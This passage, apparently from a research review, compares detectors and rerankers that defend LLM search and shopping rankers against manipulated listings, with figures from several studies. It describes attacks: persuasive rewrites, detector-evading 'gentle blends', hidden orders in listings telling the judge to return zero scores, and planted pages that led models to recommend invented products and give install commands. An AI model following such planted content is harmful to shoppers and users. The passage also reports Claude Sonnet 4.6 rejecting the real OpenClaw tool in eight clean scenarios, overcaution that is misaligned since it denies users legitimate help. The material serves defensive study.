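SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the reasoning attacks and 96.2% of the review attacks, while the safety classifier had caught less than 1% of the same attacks. SCI-Defense wrongly flagged 1.2% of the 5,754 honest texts, which would still mean many false flags in a large catalogue. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved their target into the top three. The share of attacked listings in the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%.

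The system also does less damage to other sellers than the defences that change every listing. The researchers tested it on the same 240 attacks they used for paraphrasing and truncation. It blocked 104 of the 105 successful attacks, as many as truncation did. It pushed six honest listings out of the top three, while paraphrasing and truncation each pushed out at least seven times as many. Like paraphrasing, it needs one model call per candidate.

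The system detects attacks much less reliably on web pages than on Amazon products. Recall on products was 97.5% for reasoning attacks and 100% for reviews, but on web pages it was 50% and 77%. Of the 82 attacks that the system missed, 70 promoted web pages. An argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch and seldom criticizes a competitor. The missed attacks had an average score of 0.17 for comparative claims, compared with 0.69 for all attacks. For guided narrative, they averaged 0.57, compared with 0.82 for all attacks.

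At a lower threshold of 0.45, a single device at 0.7 is enough for a flag, and the system catches 45 of the 82 missed attacks, but the overall false positive rate rises to 2.5%. Web pages could probably tolerate a lower threshold than products, because the system wrongly flagged only 0.4% of honest web pages at the original threshold. However, the web test was small, with 96 queries, and most targets were already in the top three, so only 30 attacks promoted a page into the top three.

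The paper's authors have an interest in the result, since one of the four lists TopCited.ai as an affiliation and SCI-Defense already runs in production at topcited.ai. All the published tests ran offline on research data, so they don't show how the system performs against real sellers.

### What the judge responds to

Yu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones matter.

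| Version | Recall: reasoning | Recall: review | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.2% |
| Without guided narrative | 58.7% | 40.1% | 1.1% |
| Without comparative claims | 76.9% | 94.6% | 1.2% |
| Without authority | 89.6% | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| Without the boost | 4.2% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Without the judge | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

The judge makes almost all of the detections, and it needs the boost to do so. Without the boost, the hose review would keep its weighted sum of 0.34 and pass, because CORE attacks rely on one or two devices rather than all five. The exact weights hardly matter, since recall never fell when the researchers tried 200 random sets of weights at the same threshold.

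The two devices that catch CORE attacks, guided narrative and comparative claims, are also the two for which the researchers cite the CORE paper as a source. The prompt's example of a high narrative score, with its numbered steps and final verdict, closely resembles a CORE reasoning attack. The rubric was written with knowledge of these attacks, which partly explains its high recall. Checking for authority caught no additional CORE attacks and caused more than half of the false flags, but the researchers kept it for attacks that invent endorsements.

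They also disclosed that they changed the design after seeing test results. An earlier version, which measured how similar the candidates were to each other, blocked only 348 of the 467 successful attacks. They dropped the measure and chose a new threshold on the validation data, where the simpler version had also done better. That is a reasonable way to handle the change, though the test set was no longer entirely unseen.

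The judge responds to something other than length, although the simple length check also separated these attacks from honest texts almost perfectly. When the researchers compared attacks and honest texts of similar length, the judge's AUROC stayed between 0.88 and 0.98, while the length check's AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.58 at the two ends of the range where the lengths overlapped.

Attacks that the researchers cut to the length of an honest text were harder to catch. The judge still usually scored them above honest texts, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96 depending on how much of the argument survived. But at the threshold of 0.55, the system flagged only 6.5–17.7% of them.

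These two results are compatible because most honest texts score close to zero. The 172 shortened attacks that reached the top three and escaped detection had an average score of 0.28, which is higher than nearly all honest texts, and so produces a high AUROC, but is still far below the detection threshold of 0.55. SCI-Defense barely reduced the shortened attacks' success rate, from 17.5–19% to 15–19%. The lower threshold cut the success rate of the version that kept the most of the argument from 17.5% to 5.4%, but it worked less well on the other two.

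A judge might also recognize these attacks because the same model wrote them. To test this, the researchers gave 720 of the texts to GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. The two judges agreed on 98.9% of the flags, and GPT-4o had a slightly higher AUROC (0.997 against 0.995). This suggests that the choice of model matters little, though both models come from the same family. The wording of the prompt mattered more. When the researchers paraphrased it, the AUROC stayed at 0.946 or higher, but only 71.7% of 180 texts got the same verdict in all five scorings. A seller's text near the threshold could therefore pass or fail depending on how the platform worded the prompt.

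### Manipulation that does not argue

Yu and colleagues then tested other kinds of manipulation without changing the thresholds. The first six rows below are short texts added to 120 listings each, and the other five are rewrites of 480 listings each.

| Text | Share flagged | Queries in which it improved the target's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Added: invented endorsements | 100% | 19.2% |
| Added: invented popularity | 100% | 20.8% |
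| Added: inflated specifications | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| Added: gentle blend of devices | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| Added: block of search terms | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Added: use-case saturation | 0.8% | 17.5% |
| Rewrite: invented quotations | 69.8% | 12.7% |
| Rewrite: invented citations | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Rewrite: invented statistics | 2.7% | 14.0% |
| Rewrite: authoritative tone | 2.1% | 13.3% |
| Rewrite: stuffed keywords | 1.9% | 13.1% |

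The two perfect results deserve some caution. The researchers told the writing model to invent certifications, expert endorsements and "officially recommended" claims, and the judge's prompt gives nearly the same claims as an example of high authority. The test of invented popularity matches the rubric just as closely.

Use-case saturation evades the judge because it contains no persuasion. A listing that claims to suit every driver and every vehicle makes no comparison, cites no expert and reaches no verdict, so the judge has nothing to score. Keyword stuffing left all five scores unchanged for the same reason. The relevance gate, which is meant to catch such texts, flagged some of the added blocks of search terms but no use-case saturation.

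The rewrites show that the judge detects only a narrow range of persuasion. Invented expert quotations raised the average authority score by 0.64, which often put a listing over the threshold. An authoritative tone raised it by only 0.06, because the rewriting model mostly added words such as "unequivocally" without naming an authority. Invented statistics raised the social proof score by 0.27, far too little to get a listing flagged. The researchers had predicted that the system would detect both the authoritative tone and the invented statistics, and they reported that they were wrong.

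Gentle blends exploit the scoring rule, even though the model that wrote them had no access to it. The model was told to combine mild authority, understated social proof and soft guidance in a natural tone that would evade manipulation detectors. A text that scores 0.6 on each of those three devices has a weighted sum of 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.39 and gets no boost, so it passes comfortably. Even at 0.7 on all three, it would reach only 0.53. Six of the gentle blends moved a listing into the top three, and the system blocked none of them.

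The judge flagged none of StealthRank's 1,776 published optimized strings, but for a different reason. Their prose is too broken to make an argument. The perplexity filter caught nearly all of the strings that the system detected.

Because the system is narrow, it rarely penalizes honest editing. It flagged 1.7% of rewrites that changed only the style, which is close to its usual false positive rate. Of these rewrites, 44 had reached the top three, and the system demoted none of them, whereas paraphrasing and truncation had pushed most of them back out.

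### A judge with a broader question

The GEO-BENCH judge is Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Its prompt describes content meant to influence an AI ranking or recommendation system rather than to inform a human reader about the item. The examples include instructions aimed at the AI, garbled text, and exaggerated claims of authority that give a buyer no information. The judge receives one description, without the query or the competing items, and answers "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes".

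Nimase and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 6% of original descriptions, to match the keyword filter's false positive rate. As with the keyword filter, they measured how much gain remained after replacing every flagged text with its original, because recall alone can mislead. Suppose ten listings are rewritten, and two gain 0.5 in normalized rank while the other eight gain nothing, for a mean gain of 0.10. Flagging three of the useless rewrites gives 30% recall but leaves the mean gain at 0.10, while flagging only the two effective ones gives 20% recall and removes the whole gain.

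Residual gain captures this difference. For n edited listings,

residual gain = (1/n) × Σ gain(i) × pass(i),

where pass(i) is 1 if the filter misses edit i and 0 if it flags it.

| Method | AUROC | Flagged at 6% FPR | Mean gain | Residual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized string: StealthRank | 1.00 | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 0.98 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 |
| Rewrite with added statistics | 0.96 | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 |
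| TAP, written by Llama | 0.95 | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 |
| Rewrite with added citations | 0.93 | 63% | 0.098 | 0.030 |
| Rewrite combining all styles | 0.91 | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 |
| TAP, written by Qwen | 0.88 | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| Summary for LLM readers | 0.83 | 18% | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.72 | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 |

The judge's AUROC was above 0.7 for every method that gained at least 0.05, so it can distinguish effective manipulation from original text to some degree, but it is not an effective filter. It flagged 31% of the rewrites that combined all the styles but removed only 14% of their gain, because most of the rewrites it flagged hadn't worked. More than 90% of the listings that the combined-style rewrites moved to first place passed the filter.

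Part of the gap between AUROC and recall comes from how the researchers calculated them. They measured AUROC within each of the five datasets and averaged the results, but they applied a single threshold to all five for recall. The judge scores some catalogues as more suspicious than others. With a 5% threshold set on four datasets and applied to the fifth, it flagged 13 of the 30 original descriptions in one small product catalogue. A platform that calibrated the judge on its own listings might get better results than those in the table.

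The two TAP rows show that detection also depended on which model wrote the text. TAP, which searches for promotional text by testing it on the ranker, was about equally effective with either writing model, but the judge caught 60% of Llama's texts and only 22% of Qwen's. The Qwen writer is the same model as the judge. Yu and colleagues worried that a judge might recognize its own family's writing more easily. The opposite happened here, perhaps because a model writes what it would classify as normal product copy.

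Adding the keyword filter helps because it catches different texts. Flagging a description when either filter fires cut the residual gain of the combined rewrite to 0.015, at a combined false positive rate of about 10%. The Qwen version of TAP kept the largest residual gain of any method, 0.081.

### Why the two judges disagree

The studies share eight rewriting methods and one kind of optimized string. The table leaves out the four methods that only change style. For SCI-Defense, the first four rows below show the whole system and the last row shows the judge alone.

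| Method | SCI-Defense: AUROC | SCI-Defense: flagged | GEO-BENCH judge: AUROC | GEO-BENCH judge: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 0.98 | 70% | 0.98 | 76% |
| Added citations | 0.95 | 13% | 0.93 | 63% |
| Authoritative tone | 0.69 | 2% | 0.72 | 10% |
| Added statistics | 0.75 | 3% | 0.96 | 74% |
| StealthRank strings | not reported | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |

The two judges have almost the same AUROCs on citations and authoritative tone, so much of the difference in their flag rates probably comes from their thresholds. SCI-Defense's threshold allows about 1% of honest texts to be flagged, and the GEO-BENCH judge's allows 6%. Both judges have trouble detecting an authoritative tone. Nimase and colleagues used a milder version of the authoritative-tone rewrite, without the original request for guarantee-style claims, which may have made it harder to detect.

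Thresholds can't explain the result for statistics, because AUROC doesn't depend on them, but the judge answers a different question in each case. SCI-Defense has no device that covers invented numbers, and under its prompt, the judge must treat ordinary ratings and specifications as harmless. The GEO-BENCH prompt covers any exaggerated claim that doesn't inform a buyer, so the judge has more room to object to a suspicious figure.

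The texts differ too. Amazon listings are long and already contain prices, ratings and measurements, so another number blends in. Many GEO-BENCH descriptions are only a sentence or two, so an added statistic changes a large part of the text.

For StealthRank, the difference in results probably comes mainly from the question each detector was asked. The GEO-BENCH prompt lists garbled text and instructions to the AI as signs of manipulation, and the StealthRank string described earlier contains both. The SCI-Defense rubric has no place to report either. But the tested strings also differed, since Yu and colleagues used published strings from six models, while Nimase and colleagues generated new ones with a corrected prompt format.

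SCI-Defense's narrower rubric may have an advantage on TAP texts. One in GEO-BENCH says a blender "outshines the competition" and names Smeg and KitchenAid as the losers. SCI-Defense looks for this kind of comparison, but nobody has tested it on TAP. Neither team gave both prompts to the same model with the same listings, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the question alone.

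### Writing for the judge

None of the attackers in these two studies had access to the judge, although the instruction for the gentle blends mentioned evading detectors. CORE and TAP both revise a text in response to its rank, and a seller could add the judge's score to that feedback. Nimase and colleagues warn that their detection rates may therefore be optimistic, since adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken detectors in other areas of machine learning.

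SCI-Defense gives such an attacker a clear target. A review that scores 0.8 for both comparison and narrative gets an overall score of 0.59 and fails. At 0.7 for both, it gets 0.53 and passes. At 0.6, it loses the boost and drops to 0.24, so it would pass even a much lower threshold. The seller only has to soften the strongest device slightly, and can identify it from the stated reason for a demotion. Softening might weaken the attack, as shortening did, but nobody has measured how much rank the seller would lose.

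A seller could also interfere with the judge, which reads the seller's text in the same prompt as its own instructions. A listing could contain a hidden order to return five zeros. Even a listing that only confused the judge into giving a malformed answer would pass this part of the system, because SCI-Defense records a missing or unreadable score as 0. Sending listings with missing or unreadable scores to a person would be safer.

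There is also evidence that ordinary persuasion can shift a judge's scores. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to grade incorrect solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5. They added a persuasive sentence to each solution, such as a claim that a mathematics expert had validated it, and compared the scores with and without the addition. They tested seven techniques on six sets of problems, or 42 combinations per model.

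The test included both of the models used as judges against ranking manipulation. Qwen2.5-14B gave higher average scores in 40 of the 42 combinations, though never by more than 3.4%. Combining two techniques raised its average by up to 10.6%. The scores from gpt-4o-mini rose in only about a quarter of the combinations and usually fell. Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the models are vulnerable, which is true in that each gave a higher score at least once, but it describes gpt-4o-mini rather poorly.

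The result doesn't transfer directly to detecting manipulation. A maths grader should ignore an appeal to an expert, while a persuasion judge should count it against the text, so the same sentence might make a listing easier to catch. The greater risk, which neither team tested, is a claim that the listing is neutral, such as a statement that an independent auditor found the description purely factual.

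Telling Qwen2.5-14B to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to inflate scores further, because the persuasive language appeared in its reasoning. Both judges are small models from 2024, and a current model might resist persuasion better. Larger models are not necessarily more resistant, since in the maths test the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave inflated scores more often than the 8-billion-parameter version.

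A judge can also overlook unrelated text in an otherwise good passage. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted a random, unrelated sentence at the start of passages that answered a search query well. GPT-4o, asked to rate relevance from 0 to 3, still gave 53.2% of them a 3, a score reserved for passages dedicated to the query. It gave 97.9% at least a 2, though the scale allows a 2 for an answer hidden among extraneous information. A manipulation detector might similarly miss a short sales argument inside a long, honest description, but this experiment tested only relevance ratings.

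Tamber and Lin then told GPT-4o not to give a perfect score of 3 to any passage with unrelated content. Across their variations of the attack, the share of altered passages with that score fell from about 42% to 10–11%. The stricter instruction also moved GPT-4o's scores further from human ratings, raising its average error on the four-point scale from 0.56 to 0.64 on one set of queries and from 0.46 to 0.56 on another.

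## Detectors and rankers that use more than the single text

The persuasion judge in SCI-Defense flagged only one of the 120 listings that used long lists of buyers and situations to seem relevant to any search. Read alone, such a listing is a description that mentions many uses. But a hose listing that claimed to fit every vehicle would stand out next to nine rival listings that each named two or three cars.

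Whether a listing manipulates a ranking depends on the query, the rival listings and the ranking itself, so a detector that reads only the listing lacks the rest of this information. Some methods supply part of it by comparing a listing with its rivals, training a ranker on pairs of original and rewritten pages, ranking the candidates twice, or checking the listing's claims against other sources. Researchers have tested some of these methods, but others are still only ideas.

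### Comparing a listing with its rivals

SCI-Defense includes a relevance gate for listings that inflate their relevance instead of arguing. For each listing, the gate calculates three scores against the other candidates for the same query. They measure whether the listing is unusually dense in query terms, specifications and phrases about how the product is used, whether it is unusually close to the query, and whether it makes superlative or star-rating claims that contradict the product's rating field. The gate weights the scores 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and flags the listing if their sum reaches 0.65. It needs no calls to a language model.

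The gate helped modestly against one kind of added text, a block of search terms. Yu and colleagues added such a block to 120 listings. The judge caught 8.3% of them, and the gate caught another 20 listings, raising total recall to 25%. The gate added nothing against the other five kinds of text and caught less than 1% of the CORE attacks. It wrongly flagged only about three of 5,754 honest listings.

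The weights partly explain why the gate catches so little. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a listing with no contradicted rating can reach at most 0.7, so it needs nearly the maximum for both density and closeness to be flagged. A long list of cars, trucks and motorcycles probably scores high on density but lower on closeness to a query about one hose. A lower threshold would catch more, but the gate's AUROC was only 0.73 on the validation data, which contained CORE attacks, so false flags would probably rise quickly.

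Closeness to the query is an unreliable sign of manipulation because the best honest listing should also be close to it. Yu and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the similarity they would expect from a relevant product. They had decided in advance to keep the correction only if neither the false positive rate nor the AUROC got worse, and they dropped it because the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.7318 to 0.7301.

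An earlier version of the detector also measured similarity between candidates. That measure, since dropped, failed because most attacks weren't unusually similar to their rivals. The system combined it with the persuasion score, so low similarity reduced the combined score even when persuasion was high. The published settings give weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.45. If the larger weight applied to persuasion, the hose review's score of 0.65 would contribute only 0.39, and the review would pass unless similarity added enough to reach the threshold. Of the attacks that the earlier version missed, 86% had a persuasion score above its threshold. The added context made this detector worse because similarity had little to do with the attack.

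### Training a reranker on pairs

GEO Defender, a defence for AI search by Li and colleagues, retrains the reranker to place optimized pages lower. The reranker is the small model that picks five of ten pages for the main model to read. GEO Defender also gives the main model written guidance on which sources to trust.

Each training example has a query, an honest page, a copy of that page rewritten by a GEO method, and another honest page for the same query. The reranker learns to prefer both honest pages to the rewritten copy. Without the comparison between the copy and the other honest page, it might learn only the quirks of the matched pairs.

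The researchers froze the reranker's existing weights and trained a small set of additional ones, so the training produces a correction to the old ranking. For a page d, the correction, which they call the residual, is

r(d) = log [π_new(d) / π_old(d)].

Here, π_old(d) is the page's share of the ranking probability before training. To calculate it, the software takes the exponential of every page's score and divides each result by their sum. π_new(d) is the same share after training. A positive residual promotes a page and a negative one demotes it. For each preference, training reduces

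loss = −log σ(β × [r(honest page) − r(rewritten page)]),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is set to 0.1.

Suppose the old reranker scores a rewritten page at 3.0 and an honest page at 1.0. After training, the rewritten page scores 0.5 and the honest page 1.1, so the honest page now ranks higher. Both pages are in the same list, so the sums cancel and the loss depends only on how much each score changed, not on which page ends up ahead. The honest page gained 0.1 and the rewritten page lost 2.5, a difference of 2.6, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.57.

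Training could also satisfy both preferences by promoting one honest page far above the others. A consistency term discourages this by adding a penalty of

[r(original page) − r(other honest page)]².

If training raises both honest pages by the same amount, the penalty is zero and their order doesn't change. If it raises one by 2 and leaves the other alone, the penalty is 4. The penalty is then multiplied by 0.15 to keep it smaller than the main terms.

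The written guidance is a library of rules compiled by a second language model. Each rule describes signs of manipulation, signs that a similar page is honest, when the rule applies, and whether to use the page, keep it as a fallback or ignore it. The main model answers practice questions using the current library. The second model then compares good answers with those that cited a rewritten page or ignored useful honest ones, and proposes changes to the rules. This process used 36 practice cases, drawn from 12 queries and three rewriting methods. The library then stays fixed and is included in the main model's prompt, so the main model needs no retraining.

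The researchers tested GEO Defender on the same 616 rewritten pages as the perplexity filter and the fixed warning. The 88 queries and four of the seven rewriting methods had not appeared in training. Across the five main models, GEO Defender reduced the average attack success rate (the share of answers that cited the rewritten page) from 50.32% to 6.20%, and the rate stayed below 8% for every model. With the fixed warning, the average was 46.98%.

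With the defence, answers cited 94.12% as many honest pages as answers written when no page had been manipulated, up from 87.80% without it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 raised that average by citing more honest pages than they did without manipulation, at 105% and 104%, while the other three models stayed at 87–88%. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated about a quarter of the defended answers better than those written without manipulation and about a quarter worse.

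Li and colleagues also tested the two parts separately with GPT-5.5 as the main model.

| Defence | Attack success | Honest evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| Retrained reranker only | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| Written guidance only | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| Both | 5.03% | 86.68% |

The reranker and the guidance each remove most of the attacks on their own, but the guidance also makes GPT-5.5 cite fewer honest pages. Adding the guidance to the reranker halves the remaining attacks but lowers honest evidence by 12 points, so a search company might reasonably prefer the reranker alone.

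### Manipulation or a rewriting style

These are the best results of any defence against fluent, factual rewrites, but they don't show what the reranker has learned. In the test, a language model had optimized every attack page, and every honest page was an ordinary web page. A reranker that only demoted text with the style of an optimized rewrite would do very well. The results on the four new methods show that the style isn't specific to one tool, but all seven tools rewrite pages for the same purpose.

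The comparison with rivals also happens only in training. In use, the reranker scores each page separately, from the query and the page's text. It isn't given the rank the page would have had without the rewrite, so it must rely on how the page is written.

The size of the drop suggests that the defence does more than cancel the attacker's gain. The ordinary reranker chose 345 of the 616 rewritten pages, or 56%. A random page would be chosen half the time, so if the source pages were typical, many of them would have been chosen, and probably cited, without any rewriting. An attack success rate of 6.20% therefore probably means that a rewritten page ranks well below its original. This follows from the training, which teaches the reranker to rank another honest page above the rewritten copy even when that page is worse than the original.

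A search company may want such a deterrent, but a publisher who used the same tool to tidy up an accurate page would suffer the same loss, and the test includes no such publisher. Adding honest rewrites to the unmanipulated pages would show how often this happens. Zheng and colleagues included honest rewrites when they trained their detector for planted false claims, so the data isn't hard to make. Li and colleagues' test also included no attacker who revised a page using the defended reranker's scores.

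### Ranking again with only the facts

A platform could also test a listing's effect directly by ranking the candidates with their full text, ranking them again with only the basic facts, and checking whether the facts explain the difference. Nobody seems to have tested this proposal as a detector, but experiments have used parts of it. Nimase and colleagues ranked the original and edited versions of each list in the same ten shuffled orders. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* replayed saved pages so that any change in rank came from the edited page. A platform wouldn't have the original text that both experiments used, so it would have to construct a substitute.

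On a shopping site, the substitute could be the structured fields, such as name, price, customer rating and compatible vehicles. The check would go like this:

1. Rank the ten full listings in ten shuffled orders and record each product's median rank.
2. Do the same with only the structured fields of all ten products.
3. For any product that is several places higher with its full text, extract the factual claims from its description, add them to its fields in neutral wording, and rank again.

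Suppose the Gates hose has a median rank of 8 on its fields alone and 2 with the invented review. The review makes one factual claim a shopper might care about, that the rubber resists oil and ozone. If adding that claim to the fields moves the hose to sixth place, it explains two of the six places gained, and the other four come from something else in the text. Now suppose another hose makes the same jump because its description names the exact engine in the query, which the seller forgot to enter in the fields. Adding the engine to the fields moves that hose to second place, so the missing fact explains the whole jump. The third step adds extra facts only for the suspected product, which biases the check in the seller's favour.

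The first two steps take 20 ranking calls instead of one. Checking one suspicious product adds a call to extract its claims and ten more rankings, for a total of 31. That is too many to run on every search, but a platform that audited one search in a hundred would raise its average from 1 call to about 1.3. Web pages have no structured fields, so the platform would also need one call per page to extract the facts, though it could store the results.

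The second ranking is necessary because a result can look manipulated when it isn't. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a test called SearchGEO that adds pages promoting invented brands to an AI system's search results. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it had moved from a reference answer towards the claim in the added pages. Without those pages, 38 of 572 answers still scored at least 0.5, mostly on health questions where the reference answer was very cautious. So they subtracted each model's score without the added pages from its score on the same question with them.

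The check would miss small gains. Honest listings moved by an average of 0.68 places when a model paraphrased every listing neutrally, so a change of one place is not evidence of manipulation. Yet the best stylistic rewrite in GEO-BENCH gained only 1.1 places on average in a list of ten. The check is better suited to large jumps like the hose's. It would also accept invented facts, because extraction keeps a made-up test result just as it keeps a real one.

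### Disagreement between rankers

A detector might use less compute by ranking the same listings with a cross-encoder, which scores each listing's match with the query separately. If a language model ranks a listing high and the cross-encoder ranks it low, something other than its match with the query may explain the high rank.

Using several language models wouldn't help much, because they respond to similar text. Nimase and colleagues compared the gains from 15 manipulation methods and found rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between different language models, where 1 means the methods rank in the same order. The correlations between language models and the cross-encoder were only 0.17 to 0.59.

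| Method | Mean gain with Llama | Mean gain with the cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 0.105 | −0.103 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | −0.029 |
| Added citations | 0.098 | 0.004 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.051 |
| Rewrite combining all styles | 0.125 | 0.122 |
| Promotional text found by repeated search (TAP) | 0.179 | 0.129 |
| Promotional text written in one attempt | 0.053 | 0.135 |
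| Optimized string: StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.115 |

Disagreement between the two kinds of ranker could reveal added quotations, and perhaps added statistics and citations. It looks much less useful against the two strongest methods, TAP and the combined rewrite, because they raise a listing's position with both kinds of ranker. StealthRank strings work better with the cross-encoder, possibly because they repeat product words.

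The table also compares each listing before and after editing, which a platform can't do. A platform would see only that two rankers rank a listing differently, which also happens with honest listings, for example when a product suits the query but its seller uses different words. Nimase and colleagues didn't propose using this difference as a detector or measure how often it would flag honest items, and they caution against treating the cross-encoder as the true measure of relevance. The difference might still help a platform choose which listings to rank again using only the facts.

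### Checking claims against outside sources

Some manipulated listings contain lies that a lookup would expose. In the SIREN trials, invented review figures took the wildlife tour operator to first place. They gave it a ranking of first among 123 activities and a rating of 4.9 from 1,057 reviews. One edited link title included the claim that a live widget from a named review site confirmed the ranking, which anyone could disprove by opening the site. The models had only the saved pages, so the trials don't show whether a model that could look up the ranking would have done so.

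A marketplace can check more than a search engine can, since it already has prices, ratings and often compatibility data. Yu and colleagues conclude that their persuasion judge needs a "second reader" that checks a listing against the query and the catalogue. It would check whether the listing claims an unusual range of uses for its category, and whether its confident claims and statistics are true. They didn't build one, because they had found these gaps on their test data and a detector designed around that data would need testing on new data.

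Such a check could not disprove much of the hose review. A catalogue could show whether the Toyota kit fits the same cars, but not whether a rival's hose kinked in the narrator's engine. The platform could ask the seller for evidence, but that would take an investigation, which is more work than looking up a part.

Checking claims also doesn't help when every claim is true. The rewriting methods in Li and colleagues' test are meant to preserve the original pages' facts, so a perfect fact-checker would pass the rewritten version of any accurate page. It would also pass a listing that describes a product's real strengths at length and leaves out its weaknesses.

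Outside sources can be planted too. Chen and colleagues varied how many planted pages supported an invented brand in a test on Gemini 3 Flash, a vulnerable model. When the pages appeared to come from different kinds of source, the model recommended the brand in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source had no such effect, and the pages' positions in the search results made no significant difference. A checker that counts agreeing sources would therefore favour a seller who publishes under several names, as the Chinese promotional network did with its 1,985 accounts.

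The researchers recommend tracing where pages come from and checking whether sources that agree are independent, but they didn't test either defence. A platform might compare publication dates, account histories or the original source of a statistic, but a careful publisher can vary all of these.

Voting has a similar problem. One published defence has a model read each source separately and then combines the answers, so that no single page has much influence. But if ten sellers' pages each recommend their own hose, the vote is a ten-way tie. Nestaas and colleagues think the defence could work for simple facts, such as who is president, but doubt that it applies to a choice between competing products.

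Nestaas and colleagues also consider having the model show which text led to its choice. A shopper might then notice that a camera won because of a claim on its page about funding world peace. However, reliable attribution is still unsolved, and many shoppers wouldn't read the explanation. Sellers would read it to learn which sentences had worked.

### Models that resist without a separate detector

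Some models recommend planted products far less often than others, even without a defence. SearchGEO tested 13 models available in May 2026 on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and six times with planted ones, giving 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the invented product or service. No clean answer did so, so any success can be attributed to the planted pages.

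The attack success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and averaged 13.4%. The most effective attacks were a page from a fake authority, three pages that agreed without citing one another, and three pages that cited one another.

| Model | All six attacks | Fake authority | Agreeing pages | Pages citing one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
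| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time on average. On Gemini 3 Flash, they succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for false evidence hidden in the same places. This fits the SIREN result that plain claims work better than commands.

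These rates apply only after a planted page has been found. The researchers put the planted pages at the top of the first search's results, but a real attacker would have to get them there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the product, but even these failed attacks moved its answer noticeably towards the planted claim in eight of 264 cases.

The two most resistant models seem to resist in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages might be coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied more on what it had learned in training. That protects it from invented brands but might also make it overlook good new products. SearchGEO can't test for this, because every unfamiliar brand the researchers planted was fake.

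They also compared two changes to the system's setup. The first was a prompt with instructions to rank sources by reliability, look for two or three independent sources, and treat web content as potentially hostile. It was based on security guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards. The second change was to use the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with its own instructions and tools.

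| Model | Attack success: no defence | Security prompt | OpenClaw setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The security prompt helped all three models, but choosing a different model could help more. Even with the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash recommended planted products about twice as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 did without it. Asking for two or three independent sources may offer little protection when an attacker has planted three. Gemini 3 Flash still recommended the product in 54.5% of cases where the pages agreed, although MiniMax-M2.7 did so in only 6.8%. The OpenClaw setup more than doubled the success of fake authorities against Gemini 3 Flash, from 27.3% to 59.1%, but reduced it for the other two models. The researchers didn't determine which part of the setup caused these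 changes.

Asking a model to review its own answer is a poor substitute for these defences. On the consumer technology questions, models rated the credibility of their own manipulated answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average. GPT-5.4-mini, which was not told whether an attack had taken place, rated the same answers at 0.30.

Resistance in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend "skills", which are add-ons for AI assistants, in ten OpenClaw scenarios. When three planted pages agreed on an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it and gave the command to install it all ten times, although it had rejected nearly every planted product in the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the invented skill every time. But with clean search results, it gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios. In eight, it rejected OpenClaw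 or the idea of using one of its skills, even though OpenClaw is real. It made no such mistake in 11 clean trials with another assistant and ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

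## Where honest marketing ends, and what false accusations cost

Any defence against ranking manipulation can reject something genuine, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with OpenClaw. On a marketplace, such a mistake harms a seller who did nothing wrong. Counting these mistakes requires a definition of manipulation, and the researchers who build and test detectors don't share one.

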